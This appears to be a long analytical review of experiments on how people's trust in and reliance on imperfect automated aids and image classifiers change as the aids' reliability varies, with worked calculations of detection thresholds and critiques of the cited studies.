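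People's reliance on the monitor changed much less than their trust. Yu and colleagues measured reliance as the share of trials on which people followed the monitor's suggestion, and this share stayed above 90% for all four monitors. It fell slightly for the 70% monitor. People had good reason to trust that monitor less, but following it less was a mistake. They couldn't see the glass before they decided, so their only alternative was to guess. Someone who always follows a 70% monitor is right 70% of the time, while someone who follows it on a random 90% of trials and goes against it on the rest is right 66% of the time.

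In their 2017 paper, Yu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.977 between trust and reliance for the 70% monitor. This doesn't necessarily contradict the previous point, because two curves can move together by different amounts. They also used a different reliance score in that paper, the absolute difference between the number of suggestions followed and opposed, divided by the total. Following nine suggestions out of ten gives a score of 0.8 instead of 0.9. The score measures how consistently people used the light, so someone who thought it was always wrong and opposed every suggestion would score a perfect 1.

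### Do aids below 70% reliability stop helping?

Another threshold concerns performance rather than trust. Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled earlier experiments on diagnostic aids and concluded that people do worse with an aid than without one if its reliability is below about 70%. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describe this as an informal meta-analysis of sixteen studies.

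To qualify, a study had to compare people using an imperfect aid with people working unaided. Both groups needed the same raw information, so that those with the aid could check it or ignore it. The study also had to report enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability, and its participants had to know from training or instructions that the aid made mistakes. This last condition makes the figure less applicable to a drop in accuracy. Someone whose classifier has just gone from 90% to 60% accuracy may not realize how many mistakes it now makes, and could lose more from using it than these forewarned participants did.

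Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis more formally with twelve studies. They found that aids began to help at 65% reliability, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the data are compatible with a threshold of either 50% or 70%. The figure is a reasonable rough summary of past experiments, but it is far too uncertain to use as a rule for deciding when to switch off a particular classifier.

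A more basic problem is that no single reliability threshold could be right for everyone. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) predict in *A Framework of Automation Use* that people's use of an aid will depend on the difference between its reliability and their own. The benefit to them also depends on that difference, since a person who can't tell right advice from wrong gains only from an aid that is more accurate than she is.

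Someone who can spot some of the errors can benefit from a worse aid. In the earlier formula for final accuracy, the aid gains her (1 − *p*)*rh* and costs her *p*(1 − *r*)*f*, where *p* is her accuracy alone, *r* is the aid's reliability, and *h* and *f* are her acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. It therefore helps if

*r*/(1 − *r*) > [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (*f*/*h*).

The table applies this to three people. The last column assumes that they accept 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice.

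| Person's accuracy alone | Aid helps above this reliability if she can't tell right advice from wrong | Aid helps above this reliability if she can spot many errors |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 23% |
| 70% | 70% | 37% |
| 95% | 95% | 83% |

The threshold ranges from 23% to 95%, so a pooled estimate depends heavily on who took part and how hard their tasks were. Even the figures in the last column assume that people keep checking. If they tire and start accepting half of the wrong advice, the threshold for the person who is right 70% of the time rises from 37% to 59%.

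*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports that people depend less on an aid as its reliability falls, but may keep depending on it below about 75% reliability, even when they would do better to ignore it. People can also make poor use of a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, the aid had a *d′* of 3, which corresponds to about 93% accuracy with an unbiased cutoff, but people used it so inefficiently that their results came close to those of the least efficient strategies modelled. People may therefore get little of the available benefit even from an aid that is far above the threshold for being helpful.

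### Alarms, continuous control and single labels

The program in the flight simulation failed silently. The green light stayed on, and nothing prompted the participant to make a decision. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link missing advice of this kind to complacency, and incorrect advice to automation bias. When a classifier that labels every picture makes a mistake, it gives incorrect advice. If a person has to accept or reject each label, every wrong label is shown to her, although she may only glance at it. The low detection rates from the flight simulation are therefore a poor guide to how many wrong labels she will accept. They may apply better to a classifier that sorts images by itself and leaves a person to step in when something looks wrong.

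Most classifier experiments also give people a single task, and in the flight simulation complacency disappeared when people had only one task. People in a laboratory study might therefore check labels diligently throughout a low-reliability block, while a radiologist who also has to answer the phone and get through a full waiting list might not.

The 70% figure depends on how researchers count an alarm's successes. Rein and colleagues wanted to apply it to a program that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. If such a program checked 1,000 pairs of aircraft, ten of them on course for a conflict, it might warn of eight of the ten and give twelve false alarms. It would be right 98.6% of the time if the 978 pairs it correctly gave no warning about were counted, but only 36% of the time (8 of 22 cases) if they weren't. Rein and colleagues met the same problem with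 the real program, whose reliability was above their whole confidence interval by a generous count and below it by the strictest one. The problem also affects a classifier that looks for tumours in mostly healthy patients, because its overall accuracy could stay high while it missed more and more tumours. It doesn't affect a classifier that names the animal in each picture, since every picture gets one label.

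Continuous control affects what people can learn after a fault. An operator who switches a pump to manual no longer sees how well the automatic controller would have run it, so she may not find out that it has recovered. A person who rejects a classifier's label still sees the next one, so with feedback she can notice improvement without relying on the labels. The operator can also improve the plant's output by using her own skill to compensate for a fault. Trust in Lee and Moray's plant depended partly on joint performance, so some of the recovery in trust could have come from operators learning to work around the faults. People can't work around a classifier's errors in this way, because nothing they do with one picture makes the classifier more likely to label the next one correctly.

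## How does a low-reliability block affect trust in an image classifier?

In two linked experiments at the University of Glasgow, people rated their trust in an image classifier after every label. Ingram and colleagues used a classifier that was right half the time throughout, so their 2021 results show how people react to single right and wrong labels. In a follow-up for his thesis, Ingram had each person use a classifier that was 90% reliable in some blocks and 60% reliable in others.

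### Right and wrong labels on clear and blurred pictures

In the 2021 experiment, 74 people, mostly university students, each judged 160 labels from AlexNet, a neural network trained to name the objects in photographs. The researchers cropped and blurred half of the pictures, and selected the pictures so that AlexNet labeled half of the clear ones and half of the blurred ones correctly. Participants first rated how familiar they were with what the picture showed. After seeing the label, they used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate the label's accuracy and their trust in the classifier, then kept the label or typed their own.

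| Label and picture | Mean trust | Mean rating of the label's accuracy | Labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, clear | 72.1 | 92.2 | 86.9% |
| Right, blurred | 51.3 | 59.3 | 60.2% |
| Wrong, blurred | 36.1 | 34.5 | 31.3% |
| Wrong, clear | 23.6 | 10.3 | 6.6% |

The researchers asked participants to rate accuracy for the current label alone, but trust for their whole experience with the classifier. The trust ratings must still partly measure how people felt about the label they had just seen, because trust on clear pictures was 48 points higher after right labels than after wrong ones. After a hundred labels, one more barely changes the whole experience, so if participants had followed the instruction, their trust ratings would have been almost the same in all four rows.

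On blurred pictures the gap was only 15 points. People reasonably gave middling ratings when they couldn't easily tell whether the label was right. Their decisions also got worse, although they accepted about the same share of all labels, 47% on clear pictures and 46% on blurred ones. If we treat accepting a right label as a hit and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm, the averages give a *d′* of 2.6 for clear pictures and 0.7 for blurred ones, while *c* stays slightly above zero for both. This means blur made people much worse at telling right labels from wrong ones, but not noticeably more or less willing to accept a label.

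The blurred pictures that AlexNet got wrong were apparently also harder for people, and Ingram and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the remaining gap in trust and acceptance. Before seeing any label, participants rated their familiarity with the blurred pictures at 41 out of 100 for those AlexNet got right and 30 for those it got wrong. On clear pictures, familiarity was above 92 in both cases.

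A fall in trust could also be misleading if pictures became blurred at the same time as a classifier became less accurate. If people reacted to each kind of label as they did here, their average trust would be 67 with clear pictures and 90% reliability. If the pictures became blurred but the classifier stayed just as accurate, average trust would fall to 50. If reliability then fell to 60%, trust would fall only to 45. The classifier's decline would account for fewer than five of the 22 points lost. These estimates extrapolate from a classifier that was right half the time, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

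The kind of error probably matters as well. When AlexNet labelled a rowboat as a speedboat, most people rejected the label, but their trust stayed relatively high. A low-reliability block full of near misses could therefore reduce trust less than an equally unreliable block full of absurd errors.

People who were readier to trust machines in general, as measured by a six-item questionnaire, trusted AlexNet slightly more, except when it was right about a clear picture. They also accepted slightly more right labels but no more wrong ones, so general trust in machines didn't go with over-reliance. This is only weakly reassuring, because the correlations are tiny (0.15 at most) and their statistical significance seems to depend on counting each participant four times, once for each version of the display. With 74 independent points, a correlation of 0.15 would have a *p* value of about .06.

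### Confidence displays when half the labels are wrong

The four versions of the display differed in how they presented AlexNet's confidence score. Each participant used all four, for forty pictures each. One had no score. Another coloured the label red for a score below 33%, yellow for 33% to 66%, and green for anything higher. The third gave the score as a percentage, and the fourth had a bar graph of the five most probable labels.

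Mean trust was 44.7 without a confidence score, 45.6 with colours, 47.5 with percentages and 45.3 with the bar graph. The differences were not statistically significant (*p* = .18). The displays also didn't significantly widen the gap in trust between right and wrong labels. This result is more important because a useful confidence score should make people trust some labels more and others less, which needn't raise average trust.

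People don't seem to have ignored the scores. They spent 19.2 seconds on each picture with the bar graph and 16.4 without a score, and 93% of them chose one of the three confidence displays as their favourite. But on clear pictures they already rejected 93% of wrong labels, so a score could add little. On blurred pictures it could have helped more, if AlexNet was more confident when it was right. Ingram and colleagues give only its average confidence for each set of forty pictures, about 50% to 54%, which doesn't show how well the scores separated right labels from wrong ones.

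They suggest another explanation, that a classifier that is wrong half the time is too unreliable for any display to improve trust in it. This was one reason they varied reliability in the follow-up.

### Blocks at 90% and 60% reliability

For the follow-up, Ingram used SqueezeNet, a smaller network that does the same job as AlexNet. Forty-nine people each worked through eight blocks of thirty pictures. SqueezeNet labeled 27 pictures correctly in each of four blocks and 18 in each of the other four. Ingram no longer varied how clear the pictures were, and participants rated them easy to label, at about 82 out of 100 on average.

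The experiment compared four displays: one with no cue, one with confidence scores, one with a heat map of the areas that influenced the label, and one with both cues. Each person used every display twice, once at each level of reliability. They rated how easy the picture was to label, how accurate the label was, whether they understood why the classifier gave it, and finally their overall trust in the classifier.

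| Mean trust | 90% blocks | 60% blocks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After right labels | 75.7 | 62.5 | 13 |
| After wrong labels | 57.2 | 43.2 | 14 |
| Difference | 19 | 19 | |

Average trust across all labels was about 74 in the 90% blocks and 55 in the 60% blocks, a difference of 19 points. Even if ratings after right labels and ratings after wrong labels had each been the same in both kinds of block, average trust would have fallen from 74 to 68, because the 60% blocks had more wrong labels. The remaining 13 points are better evidence that a low-reliability block lowers trust, because they come from comparing right labels with right labels and wrong labels with wrong labels.

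The difference in trust probably comes from the classifier's record, not from differences between the pictures. Each set of pictures was used at only one level of reliability, so the correct labels in the 60% blocks might have been less convincing than those in the 90% blocks. But people seem to have found the labels about equally sensible in both. Their ratings of understanding after correct labels averaged 81.9 in the 90% blocks and 80.9 in the 60% blocks, and after wrong labels they averaged 40.8 and 38.4.

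Ingram reports effect sizes as partial eta squared, which here compares the size of an effect with how much it varied from person to person. It was .60 for the reliability of the block and .47 for whether the current label was right, and he concludes that the block's reliability influenced trust more. But the current label made a bigger difference in trust points, 19 compared with 13 or 14 for the block's reliability. Neither comparison is quite fair, because a label is either right or wrong, while the blocks differed in reliability by only thirty percentage points.

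The effect of a wrong label on trust also depended on the block, and this interaction was statistically significant (partial eta squared = .18). But a wrong label went with 18.5 points less trust in a good block and 19.3 points less in a bad one, and a difference of less than a point has little practical importance.

### An error in a good block and a success in a bad one

After an error in a high-reliability block, trust averaged 57, not far below the average of 63 after a correct label in a low-reliability block. People evidently lost much less trust after an error when the classifier had a good record, and gained much less after a correct label when it had a bad one.

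Someone who followed the instructions would have trusted the classifier more after an error in a good block than after a right label in a bad block, because it is right 90% of the time in a good block and only 60% in a bad one. The opposite pattern might look like good calibration, but it isn't. Suppose someone knows that the classifier's reliability is either 90% or 60%, and starts out thinking both equally likely. After ten right labels in a row, she should expect the next label to be right about 89% of the time. If that label is wrong, she should lower her estimate only to 88%.

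The participants' trust ratings depended far more on the latest label than an estimate of the classifier's accuracy would, perhaps partly because they had just rated that label for accuracy and for how well they understood it, which would have kept their attention on it. A trust rating doesn't have to behave like an estimate of accuracy, but someone who interprets a drop in trust after an error as a change of mind about the classifier will probably overestimate how much the participant learned from the error.

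A formula like the one used earlier for the pasteurization plant reproduces the results well:

new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × (80 after a right label, 17 after a wrong one).

With these invented weights, average trust settles at 74 when the classifier is right 90% of the time and at 55 when it is right 60% of the time. In a good block, trust averages 0.7 × 74 + 0.3 × 80 = 76 after a right label and 57 after a wrong one. In a bad block, the averages are 62 and 43. All four are within about half a point of Ingram's results. Three adjustable numbers can easily fit four averages, so this match isn't strong evidence that people follow such a formula.

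People could produce these results without ever realising that a bad block had begun. Someone who followed the formula would only react to each label and gradually forget the earlier ones, yet her average trust would move more than four-fifths of the way to its new level within five pictures. Ingram's averages fit this kind of short memory as well as they fit a deliberate judgment that the classifier had become worse. Trial-by-trial ratings could help distinguish the two explanations, but he reports averages over whole blocks.

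### How the heat map is made

The heat map lays colours over a picture, with warmer colours marking the areas that contributed more to the label. An image network passes a picture through a series of layers, and the later ones produce a stack of coarse grids. Each grid records how strongly one learned feature appears in each part of the picture. MathWorks' *Deep Learning Visualizations* (2019), a post from the company that makes the MATLAB software Ingram used, describes how to turn these grids into a heat map called a class activation map by weighting them for a particular label.

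The heat at each place in the picture is

heat = *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + *w*₃*A*₃ + …,

where each *A* is the strength of one feature at that place and each *w* is how much that feature counts towards the label. Suppose the label is "cat", a whisker-like feature has a weight of 2, and a grass-like feature has a weight of −0.5. A square where the whisker feature has a strength of 5 and the grass feature is absent gets a heat of 10. A square with no whiskers and a grass strength of 4 gets −2. The program then stretches the grid to the size of the picture and colours it, so the cat's face turns red and the lawn stays blue.

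In plain class activation mapping, the weights come from the network's final layer. Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, bases them on how much the label's score would change if each feature became slightly stronger. MathWorks' *Grad-CAM Reveals the Why Behind Deep Learning Decisions* calls it a generalisation of the plain method. Ingram calls his cue gradient-weighted, but the MathWorks guide he cites describes the plain method. MathWorks also dates MATLAB's built-in Grad-CAM function to the first 2021 release, and Ingram used a 2019 release, so he may have programmed the gradient step himself. The choice of method probably made little difference to participants, because both highlight the areas that count most towards the label.

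Neither method explains how the network used those areas. Ingram cites this objection from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues for models that people can understand directly instead of explanations added afterwards. A map centred on a big cat might look much the same whether the label was "leopard" or "jaguar". It would show that the network had found the animal, but give little help in deciding whether the label was right. The map is more useful when the network has based its label on the wrong object, such as the branch behind the cat.

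### Did the cues improve trust?

Ingram predicted that confidence scores, a heat map, or both would increase trust compared with no cue, and that both together would increase it most. Overall, trust averaged 63.6 with no cue, 65.3 with confidence scores, 63.5 with the heat map and 65.4 with both, and the differences were not significant (*p* = .38). The averages for each kind of block suggest a more complicated pattern.

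| Display | Right labels, 90% blocks | Wrong labels, 90% blocks | Right labels, 60% blocks | Wrong labels, 60% blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 76.8 | 57.4 | 60.1 | 40.1 |
| Confidence scores | 76.6 | 59.1 | 63.3 | 43.6 |
| Heat map | 73.7 | 55.5 | 62.7 | 43.2 |
| Both cues | 75.6 | 56.6 | 64.1 | 46.0 |

In the 60% blocks, people gave higher trust ratings when they saw both cues than when they saw none, by 4 points after correct labels and 6 after wrong ones. In the 90% blocks, the cues made little difference. The test of whether the displays' effects differed between the 60% and 90% blocks gave a *p* value of .06, so a pattern at least this strong would appear about 6% of the time if they didn't. That test covers all four displays together, not this comparison alone. Ingram suspects that a larger sample would confirm the effect, but it might equally show that the pattern was chance.

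Even if the effect is real, it doesn't improve calibration. A cue that helped people judge individual labels would raise trust after right labels, say from 60 to 64, and lower it after wrong ones, say from 40 to 36. With both cues, trust rose after right and wrong labels, but slightly more after wrong ones, so the gap in trust narrowed from 20 points to 18.

The cues didn't help people calibrate their trust to each block's reliability either. Without cues, average trust was 74.9 in the 90% blocks and 52.1 in the 60% blocks, a difference of 23 points. With both cues, it was 73.7 and 56.9, a difference of 17 points. Trust therefore changed about a quarter less for the same difference in reliability, which Lee and See would call poorer resolution.

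The basic problem with the prediction is its assumption that more trust is better. When a classifier is wrong four times in ten, a display that makes people more trusting after its errors could easily do harm. Calling 57 better than 52 because it is closer to the classifier's 60% accuracy means reading trust scores as estimates of accuracy. On that reading, trust in the 90% blocks would already be far too low without cues, and both cues together would make it slightly lower.

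### Understanding, workload and time

The heat map improved people's sense of understanding more than their trust. Their average rating of how well they understood the classifier's decisions was 68.7 without cues and 71.8 with the heat map, the only display that differed significantly from having no cue. With both the heat map and confidence scores, the average was slightly higher, 71.9, so we shouldn't conclude that adding confidence scores cancels the heat map's benefit, even though this display didn't differ significantly from having no cue.

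The heat map raised people's self-rated understanding more after wrong labels than after right ones. In the 90% blocks the gains were about 9 points and less than 2, and in the 60% blocks they were about 5 and 3. This makes sense if the map sometimes showed that the network had relied on the wrong part of the image. However, the slider measured whether people felt they understood, and nobody tested whether they could predict the classifier's next mistake. People might also feel they understand a wrong label when the heat is centred on the right object.

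Trust was 13 or 14 points lower in the 60% blocks, while understanding was only 1 or 2 points lower. Apparently, people could think each error made about as much sense as before but trust the classifier less because it made more of them. Explaining a classifier's errors won't necessarily restore trust that people have lost because the errors are frequent.

After each block, participants also filled in NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. Their average score rose from about 159 after the 90% blocks to 177 after the 60% blocks, presumably because they had to correct four times as many labels. The displays had no significant effect on the score (*p* = .22), but people spent 17.6 seconds per picture without cues and 20.7 with both, which adds about a minute and a half to a block of thirty. The extra time seems hard to justify if the cues don't improve decisions,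 but 45% of participants chose the display with both cues as their favourite, and only 16% chose the one without any. The heat map alone was the least popular, at 8%.

The time spent on each trial also gives a rough indication of how carefully people checked the labels. If they had checked more carefully in the 60% blocks, they should have taken longer there than in the 90% blocks, both when the label was right and when it was wrong. Ingram found no significant effect of block reliability on time after accounting for whether the label was right (*p* = .54), so people may have trusted the classifier less without checking its labels any more carefully. However, each trial also included four ratings and sometimes typing, which could hide a small change in how long people looked at the picture.

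### Acceptance and the order of the blocks

Ingram's main analyses cover trust, understanding, workload and time, but not whether people accepted the labels. He reports acceptance only by display, and it was between 72.5% and 73.3% for all four. This is close to SqueezeNet's overall reliability of 75%, but people could have reached it by choosing well or badly. They accepted about 175 of the 240 labels, which could mean that they rejected all 60 wrong labels and accepted 97% of the right ones, or that they accepted every wrong label and only 64% of the right ones. The first is much closer to how people treated clear pictures in the 2021 experiment. Still, the totals don't show whether people rejected more right labels in the 60% blocks, or whether either cue helped them catch errors.

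Ingram also counted a label as accepted whenever the participant didn't press "Edit". This included cases where the participant pressed "Unsure", a separate button for pictures or labels they couldn't make sense of. If people became more doubtful in the 60% blocks and pressed "Unsure" more often, acceptance would have stayed the same.

The Covid-19 pandemic interrupted data collection, leaving Ingram with fewer than the roughly 74 participants he wanted, as in the earlier experiment. He calls the results inconclusive in his abstract. The difference in trust between blocks is large and consistent enough to be convincing despite the small sample, but the comparisons between cues are much less certain. For each display, the average trust after an error in a 90% block comes from only three pictures per person.

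The block averages also mix people who had just experienced a drop in accuracy with people who hadn't. The first four blocks included two at 90% and two at 60%, in random order, as did the last four. On average, only 2.25 of a person's four 60% blocks would have come directly after a 90% block, and 1.25 would have followed another 60% block. Half the participants would have started with a 60% block, before they had seen SqueezeNet do any better. The 13-point difference shows that the same people trusted the classifier less when it was less reliable, but it doesn't measure how far trust falls after a drop.

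Even when a 60% block did follow a 90% one, participants filled in the workload questionnaire in between and usually moved to a different display, with an explanation of any new cue. They could easily have taken the new block as a fresh start, as the participants in Yu and colleagues' experiment seem to have done with each new monitor.

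## Do users notice when a classifier gets worse?

Ingram randomized the order of the blocks, so people didn't necessarily receive good advice before bad. In all four experiments that Peters and Scharlau published in 2025, everyone received good advice first, so the results show how the same people responded before, during and after a run of poor advice.

### Two image tasks and one schedule

Sixty-one students took part in a laboratory and 70 other people online. In one task, participants sorted abstract shapes into two types by a hidden rule that combined colour, curvature and the ratio of width to height. In the other, they decided whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were real photographs or AI-generated. Each task ran once in the laboratory and once online. Everyone had already judged the 216 images alone in an earlier session.

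This advice came from a computer that drew it at random with a set chance of being right, not from a classifier. Peters and Scharlau changed that chance from block to block without telling participants. Participants who sorted shapes learned after each practice answer whether they were right, but Peters and Scharlau describe no feedback during the trials with advice.

| Trials | Chance that the advice is right | Rating of trust, distrust and use |
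|---|---|---|
| 1–48 | 90% | First, after trial 48 |
| 49–72 | 90% | |
| 73–96 | 75% | Second, after trial 96 |
| 97–120 | 60% | |
| 121–144 | 45% | Third, after trial 144 |
| 145–192 | 90% | Fourth, after trial 192 |
| 193–216 | 90% | Fifth, after trial 216 |

By the last of the three bad blocks, the advice was correct less than half the time. Its accuracy averaged 60% over those blocks and about 80% over the session.

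### What people did with the advice

The agreement rate was 77% overall, 86% when the advice was right and 45% when it was wrong. When the advice differed from a person's earlier unaided answer, the switch rate was 74% for right advice and 35% for wrong advice. (Two tables in the paper have the columns for switching and not switching the wrong way round, which would make these figures 26% and 65%. The agreement rates rule that out.)

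By Peters and Scharlau's counts, people were right on 66% of images alone and 79% with advice, while the advice was right on 80%. People could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but on average they did no better than if they had copied every answer.

People's performance at telling the two kinds of image apart, measured by *d′*, averaged 2.0 before the bad blocks, 1.3 to 1.4 during them and 2.0 again afterwards. People did no better at the end than at the start, although Peters and Scharlau had expected them to improve because seeing so many errors would teach them to reject wrong advice.

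As in the earlier worked example, this drop could have happened even if people used the advice the same way throughout. If they agreed with 86% of right advice and 45% of wrong advice in both kinds of block, their accuracy would fall from 82% in the good blocks to 73% in the bad ones. For someone with no bias towards either answer, that is a drop in *d′* of about 0.6, very close to the drop Peters and Scharlau found. They report agreement and switch rates only for the whole session, so we can't check directly whether people became more cautious in the bad blocks.

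If people did keep agreeing with the classifier at the same rates as before, their accuracy probably suffered little. They would have been right 69% of the time even in the worst block, slightly more often than when they worked alone. Some of that gain could come from practice, since they were seeing the images for the second time.

### Did trust rise or fall?

In the results, discussion and conclusion of their paper, Peters and Scharlau report that people trusted the AI less and distrusted it more after its advice got worse. Peters told Paderborn University's press office the same for *AI study shows*. The paper's abstract, however, reports the opposite, "an increase in trust and a decrease in distrust". *Is a distrust instruction helpful when interacting with a fallible AI?*, a conference abstract by Peters on the same research, uses almost the same words as the paper's abstract.

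The timing of the ratings makes a real increase in trust hard to believe. The change appeared at the third rating, which people gave right after the 45% block, before the advice had recovered. Relief at the recovery, or a contrast between the later good advice and the bad blocks, would have raised the fourth and fifth ratings, not the third. If people hadn't noticed the decline, their ratings should have stayed about the same. Growing familiarity with the system could raise trust, but then trust should have kept rising in the good blocks that followed, and it didn't.

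The most likely explanation is a mistake in the abstract, and the regression tables show how it could have happened. The coefficient comparing the third rating with the first two is +0.17 for trust and −0.14 for distrust, which would normally mean that trust rose and distrust fell. In the text, Peters and Scharlau interpret both coefficients the opposite way, as they do for people's ratings of how much they used the advice. This would make sense if the software stored high ratings as low numbers. The tables alone aren't enough to tell whether trust rose or fell, but the full text and Peters's later statement both suggest it fell.

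Peters and Scharlau also conclude that trust didn't recover when the advice did. They base this on a near-zero coefficient for the comparison between the third rating and the last two. But the third rating also appears in the comparison with the first two, and the printed weights for the two comparisons overlap. If those weights went into the regression as printed, a coefficient near zero doesn't mean that the ratings stayed the same. The predicted rating at each point is the sum of every coefficient multiplied by its weight at that point. For people with the neutral instructions, predicted trust at the third rating is then about 0.7 points below the average of the first two on the seven-point scale, while the last two ratings are about 0.2 points below that average. By this calculation, roughly three-quarters of the lost trust had returned by the end. The relative widths of the published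 intervals are consistent with the weights having been used as printed.

Either way, trust fell only modestly, by less than one point on a seven-point scale, even though the advice went from being right nine times in ten to less than half the time.

### The instruction to stay sceptical

Peters and Scharlau also tested whether telling people to be cautious helped. They told 70 participants that the AI had done very well in a validation test, that it might still make some errors, and that they should use it. They told the other 61 the same things in a different order, and added that some errors would be obvious to humans and that intuition was a useful guide even to the less obvious ones. They also told this group to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

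The sceptical instruction made performance slightly worse. Advice raised *d′* by 0.85 in the sceptical group and by 0.89 in the neutral group. Sceptical participants gained less from right advice, and the 95% interval for that difference excluded zero. They lost a little less from wrong advice, but the interval for that difference included zero.

The instruction had almost no practical effect. Judging by the agreement rates, a sceptical participant rejected about one more piece of right advice and one more piece of wrong advice over 216 images than a neutral participant. Final accuracy was 79% in both groups. There is no sign that the instruction protected anyone when the advice got worse, though it would be an exaggeration to say that scepticism does harm.

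The instruction appeared to help in only one of the four experiments, the laboratory version of the shapes task. Peters reported the expected benefit for shapes in a conference abstract, but the online version of the same task showed the reverse, so the early result was probably chance. The comparison was also weak because the neutral instructions mentioned errors too, and everyone read their instructions only before starting. According to Peters and Scharlau, a reminder that stays on screen might work better.

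### How many trials does it take to notice a drop?

Whether people should have noticed a decline depends on how much evidence they had. An ideal observer, who draws exactly the right conclusion from everything she sees, shows the best anyone could do. Suppose she knows that the classifier is right either 90% or 60% of the time, considers both equally likely, and learns after every trial whether it was right.

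An error is four times as likely from the 60% system as from the 90% system (40% against 10%), so each error multiplies the odds that she is using the 60% system by four. Each correct answer multiplies those odds by two-thirds (60% against 90%). If the first ten trials contain four errors, the odds are 4⁴ × (2/3)⁶, or about 22 to 1, that she is using the worse system.

To find the average speed, we take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If the system really is at 60%, the average gain per trial is

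0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.311.

The unit is the nat, which is like the bit but uses the natural logarithm instead of base 2. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or 3.00 nats, so at 0.311 nats per trial she needs about 3.00 ÷ 0.311 ≈ 10 trials on average. She could need many more if there is an unlucky run of right answers.

Without feedback, she has to go by how often the system agrees with her. If she is right 75% of the time on a two-choice task and her errors are independent of the system's, the earlier formula for disagreement implies that they agree on 70% of trials at 90% reliability and 55% at 60% reliability. The average gain is now

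0.55 × ln(0.55/0.70) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.30) = 0.050,

so she needs about 60 trials. She needs six times as long because a disagreement might be her own mistake.

| What the observer can use | Rate at 90% reliability | Rate at 60% reliability | Nats per trial | Trials to reach 20-to-1 odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on whether the system was right | 90% | 60% | 0.311 | 10 |
| Agreement, if she is right 95% of the time | 86% | 59% | 0.218 | 14 |
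| Agreement, if she is right 75% of the time | 70% | 55% | 0.050 | 60 |
| Agreement, if she is right 60% of the time | 58% | 52% | 0.007 | 410 |

Blocks in these experiments usually last between 24 and 50 trials. That is easily long enough to notice a drop in accuracy if users get feedback, or if the pictures are as easy as Ingram's. On a moderately hard task without feedback, even a perfect reasoner would often finish a bad block unsure that anything had changed.

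The same method helps explain why Peters and Scharlau found no clear change in trust after the first bad block. They suggest that people need longer exposure to errors, or a higher rate of them, before trust falls. But someone who is right 66% of the time on her own, like their average participant, would have had almost no evidence that the advice had got worse. If she judged the advice only by how often it agreed with her, the odds that it had got worse would be 1.1 to 1 after the 75% block. By the third rating, after all three bad blocks, the odds would still be between 5 and 6 to 1. With feedback, they would have been about 9 to 1 after the 75% block alone.

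Slow noticing could also have contributed to the flat trust ratings in Holland and colleagues' 2024 experiment, which gave no feedback either. If people working alone were right 75% of the time, then after the aid's accuracy first dropped, from 100% to 90%, even an ideal observer would have odds of only 1.4 to 1 after fifty trials that the aid had gotten worse. But slow noticing can't be the whole explanation, because the aid was guessing by the last block. Its agreement with people's own judgments would have fallen from 75% to 50%, which an ideal observer would detect in about twenty trials.

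Most of the assumptions make a change easier for the observer to detect than it would be for a real user. She knows the two possible accuracy levels, remembers every trial, and knows when the change would have happened. Real users often don't expect a change. If the observer starts out believing that the odds are 20 to 1 against one, she needs about 19 trials with feedback and 120 without. She and the system may also give the same wrong answers on hard pictures, which leaves her fewer disagreements to notice.

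The figure of 60 trials assumes that all pictures are equally hard for her. Suppose instead that she is certain of the answer on half of them and guesses on the other half, which still makes her right 75% of the time. She learns nothing about the system from the hard pictures, but she can see every error on the easy ones, so she needs only about 19 trials.

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback Is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people with no information about a model's performance relied on it more when it agreed with them more often on cases where they felt confident. This shortcut is sensible if their confidence is justified. If they are confidently wrong, though, they will trust a system less for being right and more for sharing their mistakes. They would also miss a decline that affected only hard pictures, because the classifier would still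 agree with them on the easy ones.

### Learning from feedback after every decision

Feedback gives people much better evidence, but they still don't use it as an ideal observer would. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), students classified ships in a simulated task with automated advice. After each ship, they learned the correct answer and estimated the probability that the automation's next classification would be right. Unlike a trust rating, this estimate can be compared directly with the automation's actual reliability.

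In the first experiment, reliability switched between 95% and 55% every forty ships for two groups and stayed at 75% for a third. In the second, it was 90% for forty ships, fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for the next forty, depending on the group, and then returned to 90%. Nobody warned participants about the changes. Hutchinson and colleagues found that people's estimates of reliability, on average, moved in the right direction but lagged behind the true value and never fully caught up. Their estimates also depended heavily on whether the automation had been right about the latest ship.

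The lag occurred even though participants had enough evidence to detect the change. An ideal observer with feedback would need only four or five trials to distinguish 55% reliability from 95%, and participants had forty. They seem to have noticed that the automation was getting worse without realising how much worse. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) treats these as separate questions, examining how the sensitivity and calibration of people's estimates change with their experience of a system and the obviousness of its errors.

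The combination of a slow overall response and a strong reaction to the latest outcome is puzzling, because a common model of learning, the delta rule, can't produce both with a single learning rate. Like the formula that reproduced Ingram's trust ratings, the rule moves the estimate a fixed share of the way (the learning rate) towards 100 each time the automation is right and towards 0 each time it is wrong. A high rate gives a strong reaction to the latest outcome but very little lag, while a low rate gives a long lag but hardly any reaction to a single error.

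Later modelling of these estimates, combined with data from a related experiment, favoured a version with two learning rates, in which a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one and reports the slow one unless the two are far apart. Suppose a person starts with both estimates at 90, the slow rate is 0.05, the fast rate is 0.4, and she reports the fast estimate when the gap exceeds 20 points. One classifier error takes the slow estimate to 86 and the fast one to 54, so she reports 54. If the classifier's next answer is right, the fast estimate climbs to 72, which narrows the gap to 14 points, and she reports the slow estimate of 86. Her reports swing by more than 30 points even though her slow estimate hardly changes.

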